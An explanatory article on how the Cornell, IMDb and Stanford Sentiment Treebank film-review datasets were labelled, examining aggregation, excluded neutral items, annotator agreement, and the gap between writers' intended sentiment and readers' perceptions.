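# Single gold labels and subjective judgement in sentiment datasets: SST, IMDb and the Cornell movie reviews

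## How the Cornell, IMDb and Stanford corpora got their labels

Sentiment analysis is the natural language processing task of determining whether the opinion in a text is favourable or unfavourable. Researchers train and test programs for this task on collections of labelled texts. Three of the best-known collections consist of film reviews. The Cornell movie review data appeared in stages between 2002 and 2005, and the IMDb corpus followed in 2011. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST. In all three, each text has one label, usually "positive" or "negative".

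One text in the Cornell data reads, in full, "Light, cute and forgettable." It is labelled "positive", which is defensible because "cute" is usually a compliment, but a reader could just as well treat "forgettable" as the verdict. Socher and colleagues collected readers' ratings of the sentence, which averaged 0.6 on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Under the Cornell label, a program that answers "negative" is wrong, and it is penalized exactly as much as one that answers "negative" to "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", which readers rated 0.93.

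### Gold labels, agreement and accuracy

A gold label is the single label that a dataset treats as correct for a text. It can come from the text's author, for instance through a review's star rating (a writer label), or from people who read the text afterwards (a reader label). Annotators label texts at a researcher's request, and are often crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online.

When several annotators judge the same text, an aggregation rule turns their judgements into one label. Majority vote takes the label that more than half of the annotators chose. Averaging, which needs numbers rather than categories, takes the mean and then divides the scale into classes. The two rules can give different labels for the same judgements, and in SST the choice of rule determines which sentences stay in the data.

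Accuracy is the share of texts for which a program's answer matches the gold label. A program that matches the gold label on 850 of 1,000 reviews has an accuracy of 85%, regardless of how new readers would label the other 150.

Two annotators can also be compared with each other, and here the plain percentage of matches misleads, because people who label at random will match some of the time. Kappa corrects for that:

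κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as their actual labels. Suppose they label 100 sentences. Both choose "positive" for 45 and "negative" for 35, and they disagree on the other 20, so pₒ is 0.80. The first annotator chose "positive" 50 times and the second 60 times. By chance, both would choose "positive" on 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the sentences and "negative" on 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so pₑ is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

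The correction matters most when one label dominates. If each annotator had chosen "positive" for 90 of the 100 sentences, pₑ would be 0.82, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of −0.11.

### The Cornell reviews

In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan tested whether methods that sort documents by topic could also sort them by opinion. They chose film reviews largely for convenience. Reviewers often sum up their view in a star rating that a program can read, so nobody had to label the reviews by hand.

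The Cornell reviews came from the Internet Movie Database's archive of a Usenet newsgroup, rec.arts.movies.reviews. The researchers kept only reviews with a star or numerical rating, because other rating conventions varied too much to process automatically. A program extracted each rating and converted it to positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers set aside the neutral reviews. They allowed fewer than 20 reviews per author in each class so that a few prolific reviewers would not dominate. This left 752 negative and 1,301 positive reviews by 144 people, from which they drew 700 of each at random. They also removed the ratings from the texts so that a classifier could not use them.

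Extracting a rating from a review can be difficult. Skeptric's *Thumbs Up?* (2023), a blog post that reruns the 2002 experiments, reproduces a review of *Flight of the Intruder* from the archive. The reviewer rates the film "a low 0 on the -4 to +4 scale". A program that treats 0 as the bottom of the scale would count this middling review among the worst.

The Cornell team corrected some mistakes in version 1.1, and Skeptric reprints the change log. The team removed fourteen reviews that were incomplete or not in English. It switched the labels of another eleven on the judgement of one reader, identified in the log only as Nathan. Four of these are marked "misclassification", presumably an error in the automatic step. For six others, the new label went against the reviewer's own star rating. One review with a star and a half moved to positive because it "reads positive", and five with three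 stars moved to negative, including one with the note "Pretty good, bring a friend".

One of those five is a review of Woody Allen's *Celebrity* that gives it three stars out of four and calls it a good film but a weak one by Allen's standards. Skeptric regards its negative label as an error. Six labels in 1,386 reviews will hardly change anyone's accuracy, but version 1.1 is no longer purely a record of what the reviewers thought, because one reader overruled them in those places.

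Pang and Lee (2004), in *A Sentimental Education*, used a larger set built on the same plan, which they named the polarity dataset. It has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, all written before 2002, by 312 authors, with at most 20 reviews per author in each class. One reason they give for working with film reviews is that "the correct label can be extracted automatically from rating information". This assumes that the author's rating is the correct label for the author's text, which seems reasonable for most long reviews but less so as the text gets shorter.

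### The Rotten Tomatoes snippets

Pang and Lee built the next Cornell dataset for *Seeing stars* (2005). They wanted to measure what share of a review's sentences were positive, which required a classifier trained on labelled sentences. To avoid labelling sentences by hand, they downloaded 10,662 snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects critics' reviews and marks each one "fresh" or "rotten". They describe a snippet as "a striking extract usually one sentence long". Each snippet took the label of the whole review. According to the dataset's README, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Movie Review Data*, they assumed that the 5,331 snippets from fresh reviews were positive and the 5,331 from rotten reviews were negative.

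The critic's opinion is converted twice before it becomes the snippet's label, and either conversion can go wrong. The website first turns the critic's rating into fresh or rotten, but critics use stars differently. Pang and Lee quote the site's explanation that two and a half stars out of four is always negative from Roger Ebert but can be positive or negative from some other critics, and that two stars out of five from Eric Lurio can be positive. When a critic gives no rating, the site supplies the verdict.

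A single sentence from the review then gets the whole review's label. Socher and colleagues give an example where this works badly: "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine." The reviewer gave the film three stars out of five and Rotten Tomatoes marked the review fresh, so the snippet went into the Cornell data as positive, though few readers would probably call it that.

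### The IMDb corpus

Six years later, Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, returned to whole reviews and reviewers' own ratings, on a much larger scale. The labelling rules are in the corpus's README, which Hugging Face reproduces as *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*. The core of the corpus is 50,000 reviews from IMDb, whose users rate films from 1 to 10. Reviews rated 4 or lower are negative, those rated 7 or higher are positive, and those rated 5 or 6 are left out. Each class has 25,000 reviews, and the core is split evenly into training and test sets.

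They also allowed no more than 30 reviews of any one film, because reviews of the same film tend to have similar ratings, and they kept the films in the training and test halves separate. If a film appeared in both, a program could score well on the test by learning that a certain character's name goes with high ratings, without understanding the opinions in the reviews. The dataset also includes 50,000 unlabelled reviews, of any rating, for methods that can learn from raw text.

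The home page of Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* describes the reviews as "highly polar". That fits a rating of 1 or 10, but it overstates how polar a 7 is. A 7 and a 10 get the same binary label, but each file name ends in the reviewer's rating (200_8.txt holds a review rated 8 out of 10), so anyone can check whether programs fail more often on the 7s than on the 10s. The release doesn't include a second reader's judgement of any review, so it cannot show whether readers would have guessed correctly whether the reviewer's rating was positive or negative.

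The cut-offs remain in use. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad set of tests for language models, includes the corpus with the same cut-offs and no special processing. It also notes that the corpus has no datasheet, the document in which a dataset's makers record how and why they made it.

### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

The Stanford team started from the Cornell snippets but discarded their labels. They were building a program that works out the sentiment of a sentence from the sentiment of its parts, so that "not" can flip what follows it. A single label per sentence gave the program too little to learn from, so they needed a label for every phrase.

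Socher and colleagues fetched the 10,662 snippets again from the original web pages to recover the capital letters lost in the Cornell version, and removed 57 that were entirely in a foreign language. A parser split about 1,100 of the remaining 10,605 snippets into more than one sentence, giving 11,855 sentences in total. It then broke each sentence into a tree of nested phrases, from the full sentence down to single words. The trees contain 215,154 different phrases.

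The team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate all of these phrases, including the full sentences. Each task showed ten phrases drawn at random from the whole pool, so that the text around a phrase would not affect its rating. Three people independently rated each phrase on a slider with 25 possible values: seven marked positions, from "Very negative" to "Very positive", and three stops between each pair of neighbours. The slider started at neutral, and a worker who wanted to leave it there still had to click on it. A considered "neutral" therefore can't be distinguished from a quick click on the starting position, and whether the default pulled ratings toward the middle is an open question.

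The instructions to the SST workers called the task "highly subjective" and said "we don't have a right answer in mind", apart from some minimal checks for attention. People who use SST as a benchmark score programs as right or wrong against those workers' answers.

The README, which FinClip's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank V1.0数据集* (2022) reposts, lists the release's contents as the snippets, the phrases, the trees and one number between 0 and 1 for each phrase. None of the listed files contains the three individual ratings. Hugging Face's dataset description, *Stanford Sentiment Treebank*, gives two example scores, 0.72222 for a sentence and 0.73611 for a phrase, which equal 52/72 and 53/72. Both fit a plain average of three ratings, because a slider with 25 values has 24 steps and three sliders have 72.

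By the same arithmetic, the score of 0.6 published for "Light, cute and forgettable" must be rounded, because no whole number of seventy-seconds equals 0.6. The nearest possible score is 43/72, or 0.597, and the next is 44/72, or 0.611. The README classes scores above 0.4 and up to 0.6 as neutral. If the published 0.6 is 0.597 rounded, the sentence is neutral, but it would have been positive if one of the three readers had moved the slider one stop higher.

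Why five classes, when the slider had seven marks? Socher and colleagues found that workers rarely used the two extremes or stopped between marks, so they merged the two strongest labels on each side. With the marks evenly spaced, the README's cut-offs work out like this:

| Mark on the slider | Value from 0 to 1 | Class in the release |
|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0 | very negative |
| Negative | 0.17 | very negative |
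| Somewhat negative | 0.33 | negative |
| Neutral | 0.50 | neutral |
| Somewhat positive | 0.67 | positive |
| Positive | 0.83 | very positive |
| Very positive | 1 | very positive |

The class names differ from the slider's labels by one step. A sentence that three workers all rate "Positive" is classed as "very positive", and the README's "positive" class corresponds to "Somewhat positive" on the slider. Both sets of names are in use.

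If three readers rate a sentence 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, the average is 0.63. That falls between 0.6 and 0.8, so the gold label is "somewhat positive" in the slider's wording. Neither the label nor the average shows that one reader leaned negative. Three ratings close to 0.63 could give the same average, and so would ratings of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.0. The number is an average slider position, but the README calls it "positivity probability", which is easy to misread as the percentage of readers who found the sentence positive.

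A majority vote would have treated the same readings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 differently. They fall into three of the five classes, so no class has a majority. With only two classes, positive wins by two to one. If the readings were 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, a majority vote would label the sentence somewhat positive because two of the three readers did, but the average is 0.5, so the gold label is neutral.

Socher and colleagues publish one figure for the spread of the ratings, an average variance of 9.72 on the scale from 1 to 25. This seems to be the variance among the ratings of a single phrase. If so, the typical standard deviation is about three slider steps, a little less than the distance between adjacent marks.

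### What filtering removes

Researchers use the sentence labels of SST in two main forms. SST-5 keeps all five classes. SST-2 merges the two negative classes and the two positive ones, and the neutral sentences are "simply excluded" (Potts, *Supervised sentiment analysis*, lecture slides). This reduces the training set from 8,544 sentences to 6,920, the development set (used for tuning) from 1,101 to 872, and the test set from 2,210 to 1,821. In total, SST-2 leaves out 2,242 of the 11,855 sentences, or 19%.

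Because the labels are averages, SST-2 drops both sentences that all three readers found neutral and sentences on which the readers split, say at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, but whose ratings averaged out to neutral. The released numbers don't distinguish the two kinds. The sentences that remain are therefore somewhat easier to agree about than film-review sentences in general, though some disagreement remains, as in the example of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3.

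SST can be made binary in more than one way. The dataset description on Hugging Face also suggests rounding each value to 0 or 1, which keeps the neutral sentences and labels each one positive or negative. "Light, cute and forgettable" becomes positive under rounding, but it does not appear in SST-2 if its value is indeed 0.597. Downloads also differ in whether they include phrases as separate items. Hugging Face's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2* has 67,349 training items, far more than the number of sentences in the whole corpus, so most of them must be phrases. Its 872 validation items match the sentence count.

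Researchers across the field commonly leave out reviews with middling ratings. *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (2021) follows the 2002 Cornell paper in excluding reviews with three stars out of five, and on ten-point scales it excludes those rated 5 or 6, as the IMDb corpus does. Film reviews don't require this, and in *Seeing stars* Pang and Lee also built a dataset of about 5,000 full reviews by four critics, one version of which has a "middling" class between negative and positive.

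Rotten Tomatoes had already selected the snippets before Cornell or Stanford collected them. It picks striking sentences, often from the end of a review, where critics tend to state their verdict. The *Croatian Film Review Dataset (Cro-FiReDa)* (2023) suggests how much this selection matters. Its annotators labelled sentences from reviews in general, and 59% came out neutral, mostly because reviewers spend much of their space on facts about the film. The neutral share in SST is 19%, a wide gap, although the different language and labelling scheme make the comparison loose. The Croatian scheme also has a "mixed" label, which 862 sentences received. SST's slider has no such option, so a reader who found a sentence both positive and negative had to choose a single position.

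| Corpus | Source of label | Judges per item | Scale | What was excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell reviews, 2002 (700 + 700) | Author's rating, extracted by program; one reader changed 11 labels in version 1.1 | 1, the author | Positive or negative | Neutral ratings; reviews without stars or a number; all but 19 reviews per author and class |
| Cornell polarity dataset, 2004 (1,000 + 1,000) | Author's rating, extracted by program | 1, the author | Positive or negative | Reviews in neither class; all but 20 reviews per author and class |
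| Cornell snippets, 2005 (10,662) | Rotten Tomatoes verdict on the whole review | None for the snippet itself | Positive or negative | The rest of each review |
| IMDb, 2011 (50,000) | Author's rating | 1, the author | Positive or negative; rating from 1 to 10 in the file name | Ratings of 5 and 6; all but 30 reviews per film |
| SST-5, 2013 (11,855 sentences) | Average of readers' slider ratings | 3 | Five classes, cut from a value between 0 and 1 | 57 foreign-language snippets |
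| SST-2, 2013 (9,613 sentences) | Same as SST-5 | 3 | Positive or negative | Also 2,242 neutral sentences |

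## What the writer meant and what readers perceive

IMDb labels come from the people who wrote the reviews, while SST labels come from people who read the sentences. Researchers treat both as the sentiment of a text, but that phrase can mean at least three things: the writer's verdict on the film, the impression the text makes on readers, or what the words express regardless of who wrote or reads them.

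The sentiment a writer meant and the sentiment readers perceive are usually the same, because a critic who loved a film tends to say so in plainly favourable words. For some texts they differ, and the label then depends on which one it is supposed to capture.

| Text | Writer's verdict | Readers' impression | The words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm review with a low score | Negative | Positive | Positive |
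| Favourable sentence from a hostile review, shown alone | Negative about the film | Positive | Positive |
| "I love morning classes", meant ironically | Negative | Depends on whether they notice the irony | Positive |

### Where verdict, impression and wording come apart

*Fault of Our Stars* (Abaiyan, Sutharsan and colleagues, 2026) compared the text and star ratings of 16,156 reviews of tourist attractions in Sri Lanka. A classifier labelled each text positive, neutral or negative, and three stars counted as neutral. The label and the stars disagreed in 18.6% of reviews. Positive texts with three stars were the most common mismatch, at 38% of all mismatches. Positive texts with one or two stars made up only 4%.

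The classifier matched hand-assigned labels on only 83% of a 300-review test set, and many of these mismatches could therefore be its own mistakes. Corpora like IMDb also leave out middling ratings, which removes more than half of the mismatches. By the study's figures, about 2% of all reviews had positive text with a low rating or negative text with a high one, and another 6% paired neutral text with a high or low rating. Zuhir, Salim and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Stars*, use large language models to measure the same kind of gap in app reviews.

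A low score on a warmly worded review is a correct label if the label is supposed to record the reviewer's verdict, though the text is then misleading. If the label is supposed to describe the text, the score is wrong, and a program that classifies the text correctly is marked as making an error.

A critic who pans a film may still write that the photography is gorgeous. The critic means it as praise and readers take it as praise, so writer and reader need not disagree. But a dataset that gives each sentence the verdict on the whole film, as the Cornell snippets do, marks it negative. In *Seeing stars*, Pang and Lee mention reviews that list many merits before a fatal flaw, as a reason why the share of positive sentences might not predict the rating.

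Potts, Geiger and colleagues (2020) looked for such sentences when building *DynaSent*, a later sentiment benchmark. Half of their first sample came from one-star Yelp reviews containing a sentence that a classifier had labelled positive, or five-star reviews containing one it had labelled negative. They then ignored the stars and had five crowdworkers label each sentence. A positive sentence was one that "conveys information about the author's positive evaluative sentiment". This definition concerns the writer's opinion, but only as far as a reader can infer it from the sentence. The remark about the photography is therefore positive.

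Irony is the hardest case for the idea that sentiment lies in the words alone. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, give the example "I love morning classes", which could express joy or annoyance. If the writer is annoyed, the label "positive" describes only the impression of a reader who misses the irony, and there may be more such readers than writers expect. Braun, Goudbeek and Krahmer (2020), in *Emotional Words*, cite e-mail experiments in which people overestimated how well sarcasm, sadness and anger come across in writing. When every reader misses the irony, the author's own rating may be the only sign of it.

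### Asking about the writer, the text or the reader

Annotators' answers also depend on whether the researcher asks what the writer meant or what readers perceive. Buechel and Hahn (2017), in *Readers vs. Writers vs. Texts*, tested this with 40 film-review sentences from SST and 40 sentences from a broader collection of English. Some crowdworkers rated the emotion the author expressed, others the emotion the sentence conveyed, and others how they themselves felt after reading it. Readers' own feelings can differ a great deal from the emotion a sentence conveys. The headline "Italy defeats France in World Cup Final" may upset a French football fan, although the journalist who wrote it was presumably neutral.

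Buechel and Hahn recruited 80 people for each combination of question and collection, and discarded about a third of the responses as unreliable. They then correlated each person's ratings with the average of the others' ratings. On the film sentences, the correlation (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation) was 0.53 for the question about the author, 0.41 for the one about the text and 0.40 for the one about the reader's own feelings.

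On film reviews, people agreed no better when asked about the text than when they reported their own feelings, though one might expect them to agree most about the text if the words carried a sentiment of their own. This evidence is weak, because the correlations combine ratings of pleasantness with ratings of excitement and of feeling in control. On the general English sentences, the correlation was 0.43 for both the question about the author and the question about the text.

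In a much larger follow-up, Buechel and Hahn (2022) collected ratings of 10,062 sentences from a range of genres for *EmoBank*, a corpus they first presented in 2017. This time agreement was higher on the reader question, at 0.63, than on the writer question, at 0.61. They had also reworded the reader question, asking crowdworkers to judge what an average reader would feel instead of reporting their own feelings. The new question is probably easier to agree about. Measured by average distance in points, though, agreement was still closer on the writer question.

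In both studies, the "writer" ratings are other people's guesses about the writer. Nobody asked the writers themselves, so higher agreement on the writer question doesn't show that the guesses were right. To check the guesses, researchers need texts whose authors have stated their own opinion, and film reviews with ratings are a convenient source.

### Pang and Lee's pilot

Pang and Lee ran a small pilot of this kind before they built their rating datasets. They reasoned that if people can't tell a three-star review from a three-and-a-half-star one, a program shouldn't be expected to either. They were the pilot's two subjects. They took reviews by four critics, removed the ratings, and over a number of weeks compared pairs of reviews by the same critic, judging whether the first was more positive than the second, less positive or equally positive. This let them test several levels of detail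 at once, whereas guessing star ratings would have tied them to one scale.

They measured the distance between two ratings in steps of half a star, or ten points on a 100-point scale.

| Steps between the ratings | Both subjects | Subject 1 (pairs) | Subject 2 (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 100% | 100% (35) | 100% (15) |
| 2 | 83% | 77% (30) | 100% (11) |
| 1 | 69% | 65% (57) | 90% (10) |
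| 0 | 55% | 47% (15) | 80% (5) |

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The pooled figures mostly reflect subject 1, who judged 137 of the 178 pairs. Subject 2 did better at every distance below three steps, but on few pairs. Subject 2's 80% on pairs with equal ratings, for example, is four right out of five. The two subjects read different reviews, so the gap could come from the reviews as much as from the readers.

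It also means that nobody can calculate how far the two subjects agreed. Pang and Lee thought such agreement mattered less than agreement between reader and author, because they wanted to recover the reviewer's "true" recommendation, here called the writer's verdict.

The pilot is fairly reassuring about polar labels. If one point out of ten counts as a step, the two classes of the IMDb corpus are at least three steps apart (4 versus 7), and neither subject made a mistake at that distance. But both reviews in each pair came from the same critic, so the subjects never had to compare a generous critic with a strict one.

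Pang and Lee name three obstacles. One is lack of calibration, which includes the difference between generous and strict critics. Their example is an understated writer whose high praise seems lukewarm to readers. Another is that writers assign fine-grained ratings inconsistently. The third is that the text may not fully support the rating. They quote the critic Dennis Schwartz, who admits that a review sometimes points to a higher or lower grade than the one given because it "might fail to take into consideration my overall impression of the film", which he hopes to capture in the grade.

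A reader can correct for poor calibration by learning a critic's habits, but careful reading won't help if the critic left the deciding impression out of the review.

### Guessing the author's rating

In *The Rating Game*, Borgholt, Simonsen and Hovy (2015) asked readers to guess the numerical rating a reviewer gave. They note that comparing pairs of reviews can hide large errors, because a reader who mistakes a 7 for a 3 and an 8 for a 4 still gets the order right.

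The study started with 2,000 IMDb reviews, ten from each of 200 writers. Removing reviews that mentioned the rating and setting aside others as test questions for the crowdworkers left 1,629. Five crowdworkers rated each of these from 1 to 10. Three trained annotators (two of the study's authors and a student) rated a subset of 317 with the same mix of writers' ratings as the full set.

| Comparison | Average distance, group averages | Average distance, single annotators |
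|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers and author | 0.96 points | 1.15 points |
| Trained annotators and author | 0.96 points | 1.05 points |
| Crowdworkers and trained annotators | 0.71 points | 1.07 points |

About 80% of the averaged ratings were within a point of the author's, and just over 5% were more than two points off. But some individual crowdworkers were off by nine points, the full length of the scale, and one trained annotator was once off by eight.

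These misses matter less for IMDb's positive and negative labels. Readers would have to be off by at least three points to move a review into the opposite class, rating a 7 as a 4 or the reverse. If they had to choose between "positive" and "negative" instead, a smaller error could change the class, since a 7 that reads like a 5 would probably be labelled negative.

The crowdworkers' result somewhat overstates how well crowdworkers agree with authors, because they were screened for that agreement. Borgholt and colleagues planted test reviews and dropped anyone who came within two points of the author's rating on fewer than 70% of them. The trained annotators did just as well on average, though, so the screening is unlikely to be the main reason for the good result.

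Readers in both groups also gave far fewer 1s and 10s than the reviews' writers did. Borgholt and colleagues suggest that the annotators were trying to avoid large errors. Someone who thinks a review's rating could be anything from 6 to 10, with 10 the most likely, can answer 8 and be sure of being within two points. Crowdworkers had a financial reason to do this. Averaging also makes extreme scores rarer, because five ratings average 10 only if all five are 10.

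Those two explanations are probably incomplete, because Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern without averaging each text's ratings or reporting any reward for accuracy. They asked 30 students to each describe four personal experiences and rate how positive each one was on a nine-point scale. Another 60 students then rated the texts. Writers gave pleasant experiences outside their control a mean rating of 7.90, and readers gave them 7.05. For unpleasant experiences outside the writer's control, the means were 1.73 and 2.43. For experiences within the writer's control, the gaps went the same way but were not statistically significant.

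One possible reason is that writers remember more of the experience than they write down. Another is that the writers' ratings were close to the ends of the scale, so a reader who misjudged a text had more room to err toward the middle.

### Are author ratings poor labels?

Borgholt and colleagues also trained a linear regression to predict ratings from the words in each review, ignoring their order. Its predictions of the authors' ratings were off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 0.96 for the readers' averaged ratings. When trained to predict the crowdworkers' ratings instead, it was off by 1.31. The researchers concluded that author ratings "are not optimal data labels for text-based sentiment analysis models".

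Part of the difference arises because the writers' ratings were more spread out than the crowdworkers'. A model that always predicted the average would miss the writers' ratings by 2.15 points and the crowdworkers' by 1.85. Borgholt and colleagues therefore sampled reviews so that both sets of ratings had the same spread. The errors were then 1.52 for the writers' ratings and 1.34 for the crowdworkers', a smaller but still noticeable gap.

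The study didn't rule out another explanation for why the crowdworker labels were easier to predict than the author labels. Each crowdworker label was the average of five people's ratings, which evens out individual quirks, while each author label was a single person's rating. The averages would probably be easier to predict even if authors and readers were judging exactly the same thing.

Whether author ratings are poor labels depends on what the labels are for. If they are meant to measure what a text conveys, author ratings do seem to be poor labels, despite these doubts. A grade like Schwartz's can depend on an impression that the review never mentions, and it makes little sense to penalize a program for missing it.

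If the aim is to recover the writer's verdict, the label to predict is the writer's own rating. A studio that wants to know whether viewers liked its film cares about their opinions, including those of viewers who express themselves badly. Replacing the ratings with readers' guesses would make the test easier by removing the cases in which the text misleads people.

A model trained on the crowdworkers' ratings and tested on the authors' ratings missed by 1.60 points, while a model trained on the authors' own ratings missed by 1.66. Reader labels may therefore be better for training even when the goal is to predict the author's verdict, though the difference is small and averaging might explain it too. Testing whether a program has recovered that verdict still requires the author's rating.

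### Authors, outsiders and language models

Readers easily beat the 2015 model, but that model ignored word order, so it couldn't distinguish "good, not bad" from "bad, not good". Nobody seems to have repeated the film-review experiment with a modern language model. More recent studies make similar comparisons for emotions, mostly in social media posts.

Li and colleagues had 123 people submit 729 of their own posts and mark which emotions each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Outsiders and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tried to identify the emotions the writers had marked. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, collected 7,200 posts combining text and images, with six possible emotions, and had three readers judge each of 1,440 posts. Both studies use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to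 1. A high score requires finding most of the writer's labels without adding many wrong ones.

| Study | What authors reported | Measure | Outsiders with author | Outsiders with each other | Model with author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borgholt and colleagues | Film rating, 1 to 10 | Correlation, single crowdworkers | 0.71 | 0.75 | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues | Any of 27 emotions, or neutral | F1 | 0.28 to 0.32 | Not reported as F1 | 0.40 |
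| Bagdon and colleagues | One of six main emotions | F1, single readers | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The scores in different rows aren't comparable, because choosing among 28 overlapping labels is much harder than choosing among six. Within a row, outsiders agree with each other more than they agree with the author. The trained annotators in the film study show the same pattern, with correlations of 0.90 among themselves and 0.83 with the authors. So high agreement among readers is weak evidence that they understood the writer.

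The gap between what a writer meant and what readers perceive limits how much it helps to combine readers' judgements. Combining them removes mistakes that one reader makes and others don't, but not mistakes that all the readers share. Averaging the crowdworkers' film ratings cut their error from 1.15 to 0.96 points, but a majority vote among Bagdon and colleagues' readers raised F1 only from 0.47 to 0.48.

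Shared mistakes seem to come partly from missing context. Bagdon and colleagues asked both authors and readers to describe the event behind each post. Readers' descriptions resembled each other more than they resembled the author's. F1 was 0.34 in the quarter of cases where reader and author disagreed most about the event, and 0.61 in the quarter where they disagreed least. A model trained on the author's description of the event scored 0.60, compared with 0.51 when trained on the post.

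The writers in this study reported separately what they had felt and what their post expressed, and the main emotion differed in about 10% of posts. Readers' F1 was 0.25 lower on those posts. A writer's verdict may therefore need to be divided further, into the opinion the writer holds and the opinion the writer chooses to express, and a star rating could reflect either.

Li and colleagues found that outsiders did best when the author named the emotion or wrote something like "thank you". They did badly on posts such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Authors' labels are also open to doubt. Some authors marked clearly emotional posts as neutral, and some labels looked spurious to the researchers, who kept them because nobody else can check what an author felt.

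Outsiders who shared the author's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and those who differed in at least two of these scored 0.28. The emotions the language models chose were no more likely to be right, but the models scored higher than both groups, mainly because they identified 50% of the authors' emotions, compared with 29% for the more similar outsiders.

Bagdon and colleagues trained their model on 5,760 posts labelled by the people who wrote them, so it could learn how authors tend to label their posts. The human readers had no such training and had to guess. The model significantly outperformed single readers but not the majority vote. Qwen3-VL, a general language model without this training, scored 0.49, about the same as the majority vote.

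A test closer to film ratings uses a numeric scale. Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, describe a competition entry that used GPT-5 to estimate how pleasant people said they felt, on a scale from 0 to 4. The texts were short essays and lists of feeling words by service workers in the United States. GPT-5's estimates correlated at 0.67 with the writers' own ratings, compared with 0.56 for a linear model built on BERT, an older language model. The study doesn't compare these results with estimates by human readers.

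The study includes a rough test of calibration. In trials with a smaller model, the researchers supplied example texts with their writers' ratings, either from the same person or from other people. Examples from the same person helped only slightly. This may not hold for critics, who have a whole career to develop their own way of using star ratings.

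## How far readers agree about the same text

Readers tend to agree with each other more than with the writer. SST's averaged scores don't show how closely the three original readers of a sentence agreed. While building DynaSent, Potts and colleagues had new readers label all 1,101 sentences of SST's development set, which provides one check on agreement.

### New readers for the SST development set

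Five crowdworkers labelled each sentence positive, negative, neutral or mixed. A sentence received a label if at least three of the five chose it, and otherwise counted as "no majority". Potts and colleagues compared the results with SST's own labels, after merging its five classes into positive, negative and neutral.

| Label in SST | Relabelled positive | Relabelled negative | Relabelled neutral | Relabelled mixed | No majority | Total |
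|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 367 | 5 | 23 | 34 | 15 | 444 |
| Negative | 2 | 359 | 8 | 35 | 24 | 428 |
| Neutral | 64 | 57 | 44 | 39 | 25 | 229 |

The new readers agreed with SST on 726 of the 872 polar sentences (83%) and gave the opposite label to 7 (0.8%). They judged 69 of the other 139 (16%) mixed and 31 neutral, and reached no majority on the remaining 39.

The new readers agreed with SST's neutral label much less often. By majority, they labelled only 44 of the 229 neutral sentences (19%) neutral, 121 (53%) positive or negative, and 39 mixed. They reached no majority on the other 25. SST-2 leaves out all 229 as neither positive nor negative, including the 121 that a majority of new readers judged to be one or the other.

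Potts and colleagues print all seven reversed sentences with their votes. SST labels "Hilariously inept and ridiculous" positive, but four of the new readers chose negative and one chose mixed. SST labels "Moretti's compelling anatomy of grief and the difficult process of adapting to loss" negative, but four chose positive and one chose neutral. Perhaps SST's readers responded to the grief and the new readers to the word "compelling".

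The five new readers were closely split on only one of the seven, "Nothing is sacred in this gut-buster", which SST labels negative. Three voted positive and two voted negative. None of the five chose SST's label for any of the other six. Those six labels could plausibly be mistakes, though a different reading of the task could also explain the disagreement.

The two groups had different tasks. Potts and colleagues asked whether a sentence conveyed anything about its author's positive or negative sentiment, and offered "mixed" only for sentences with no clear overall sentiment. A slight leaning is therefore enough for a positive or negative label, whereas on SST's slider the same leaning falls close to the middle.

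The aggregation rules also differ. SST averages its ratings, which can make a sentence neutral where a majority vote would make it polar. Some of the 121 neutral sentences that became polar may therefore have changed label even though readers judged them the same way.

Potts and colleagues also selected their workers. They removed anyone who disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time and had other people relabel their sentences. This cut-off is lenient, since a person picking among four labels at random would disagree about 75% of the time. But when a sentence had more than five responses, they kept the responses from the workers who agreed most often with the majority. In DynaSent's main collection, this left 75% of 808,289 responses.

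This selection probably removed much careless work, but it also makes readers look more alike than they are. Potts and colleagues acknowledge that some of the people they removed may have had "a genuinely different perspective" on the sentences.

The 83% is also agreement between two groups of readers, with each group's labels reduced to one per sentence. Individual readers would probably disagree more often. Counting "mixed" as neutral and dropping the sentences without a majority gives 78% agreement between the two sets of labels, with a kappa of 0.65.

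### What the neutral label contains

Potts and colleagues argue that neutral labels are so unstable because the middle of a rating scale covers several different cases. One is the absence of sentiment, as in "I scheduled the work for 3 weeks later", a sentence from a Yelp review that four of five workers called neutral. Another is mixed sentiment. SST labels "As a tolerable diversion, the film suffices; a Triumph, however, it is not" neutral, but four of the new readers called it mixed and the fifth negative. Readers can also choose the middle when they aren't sure what a sentence's author thinks.

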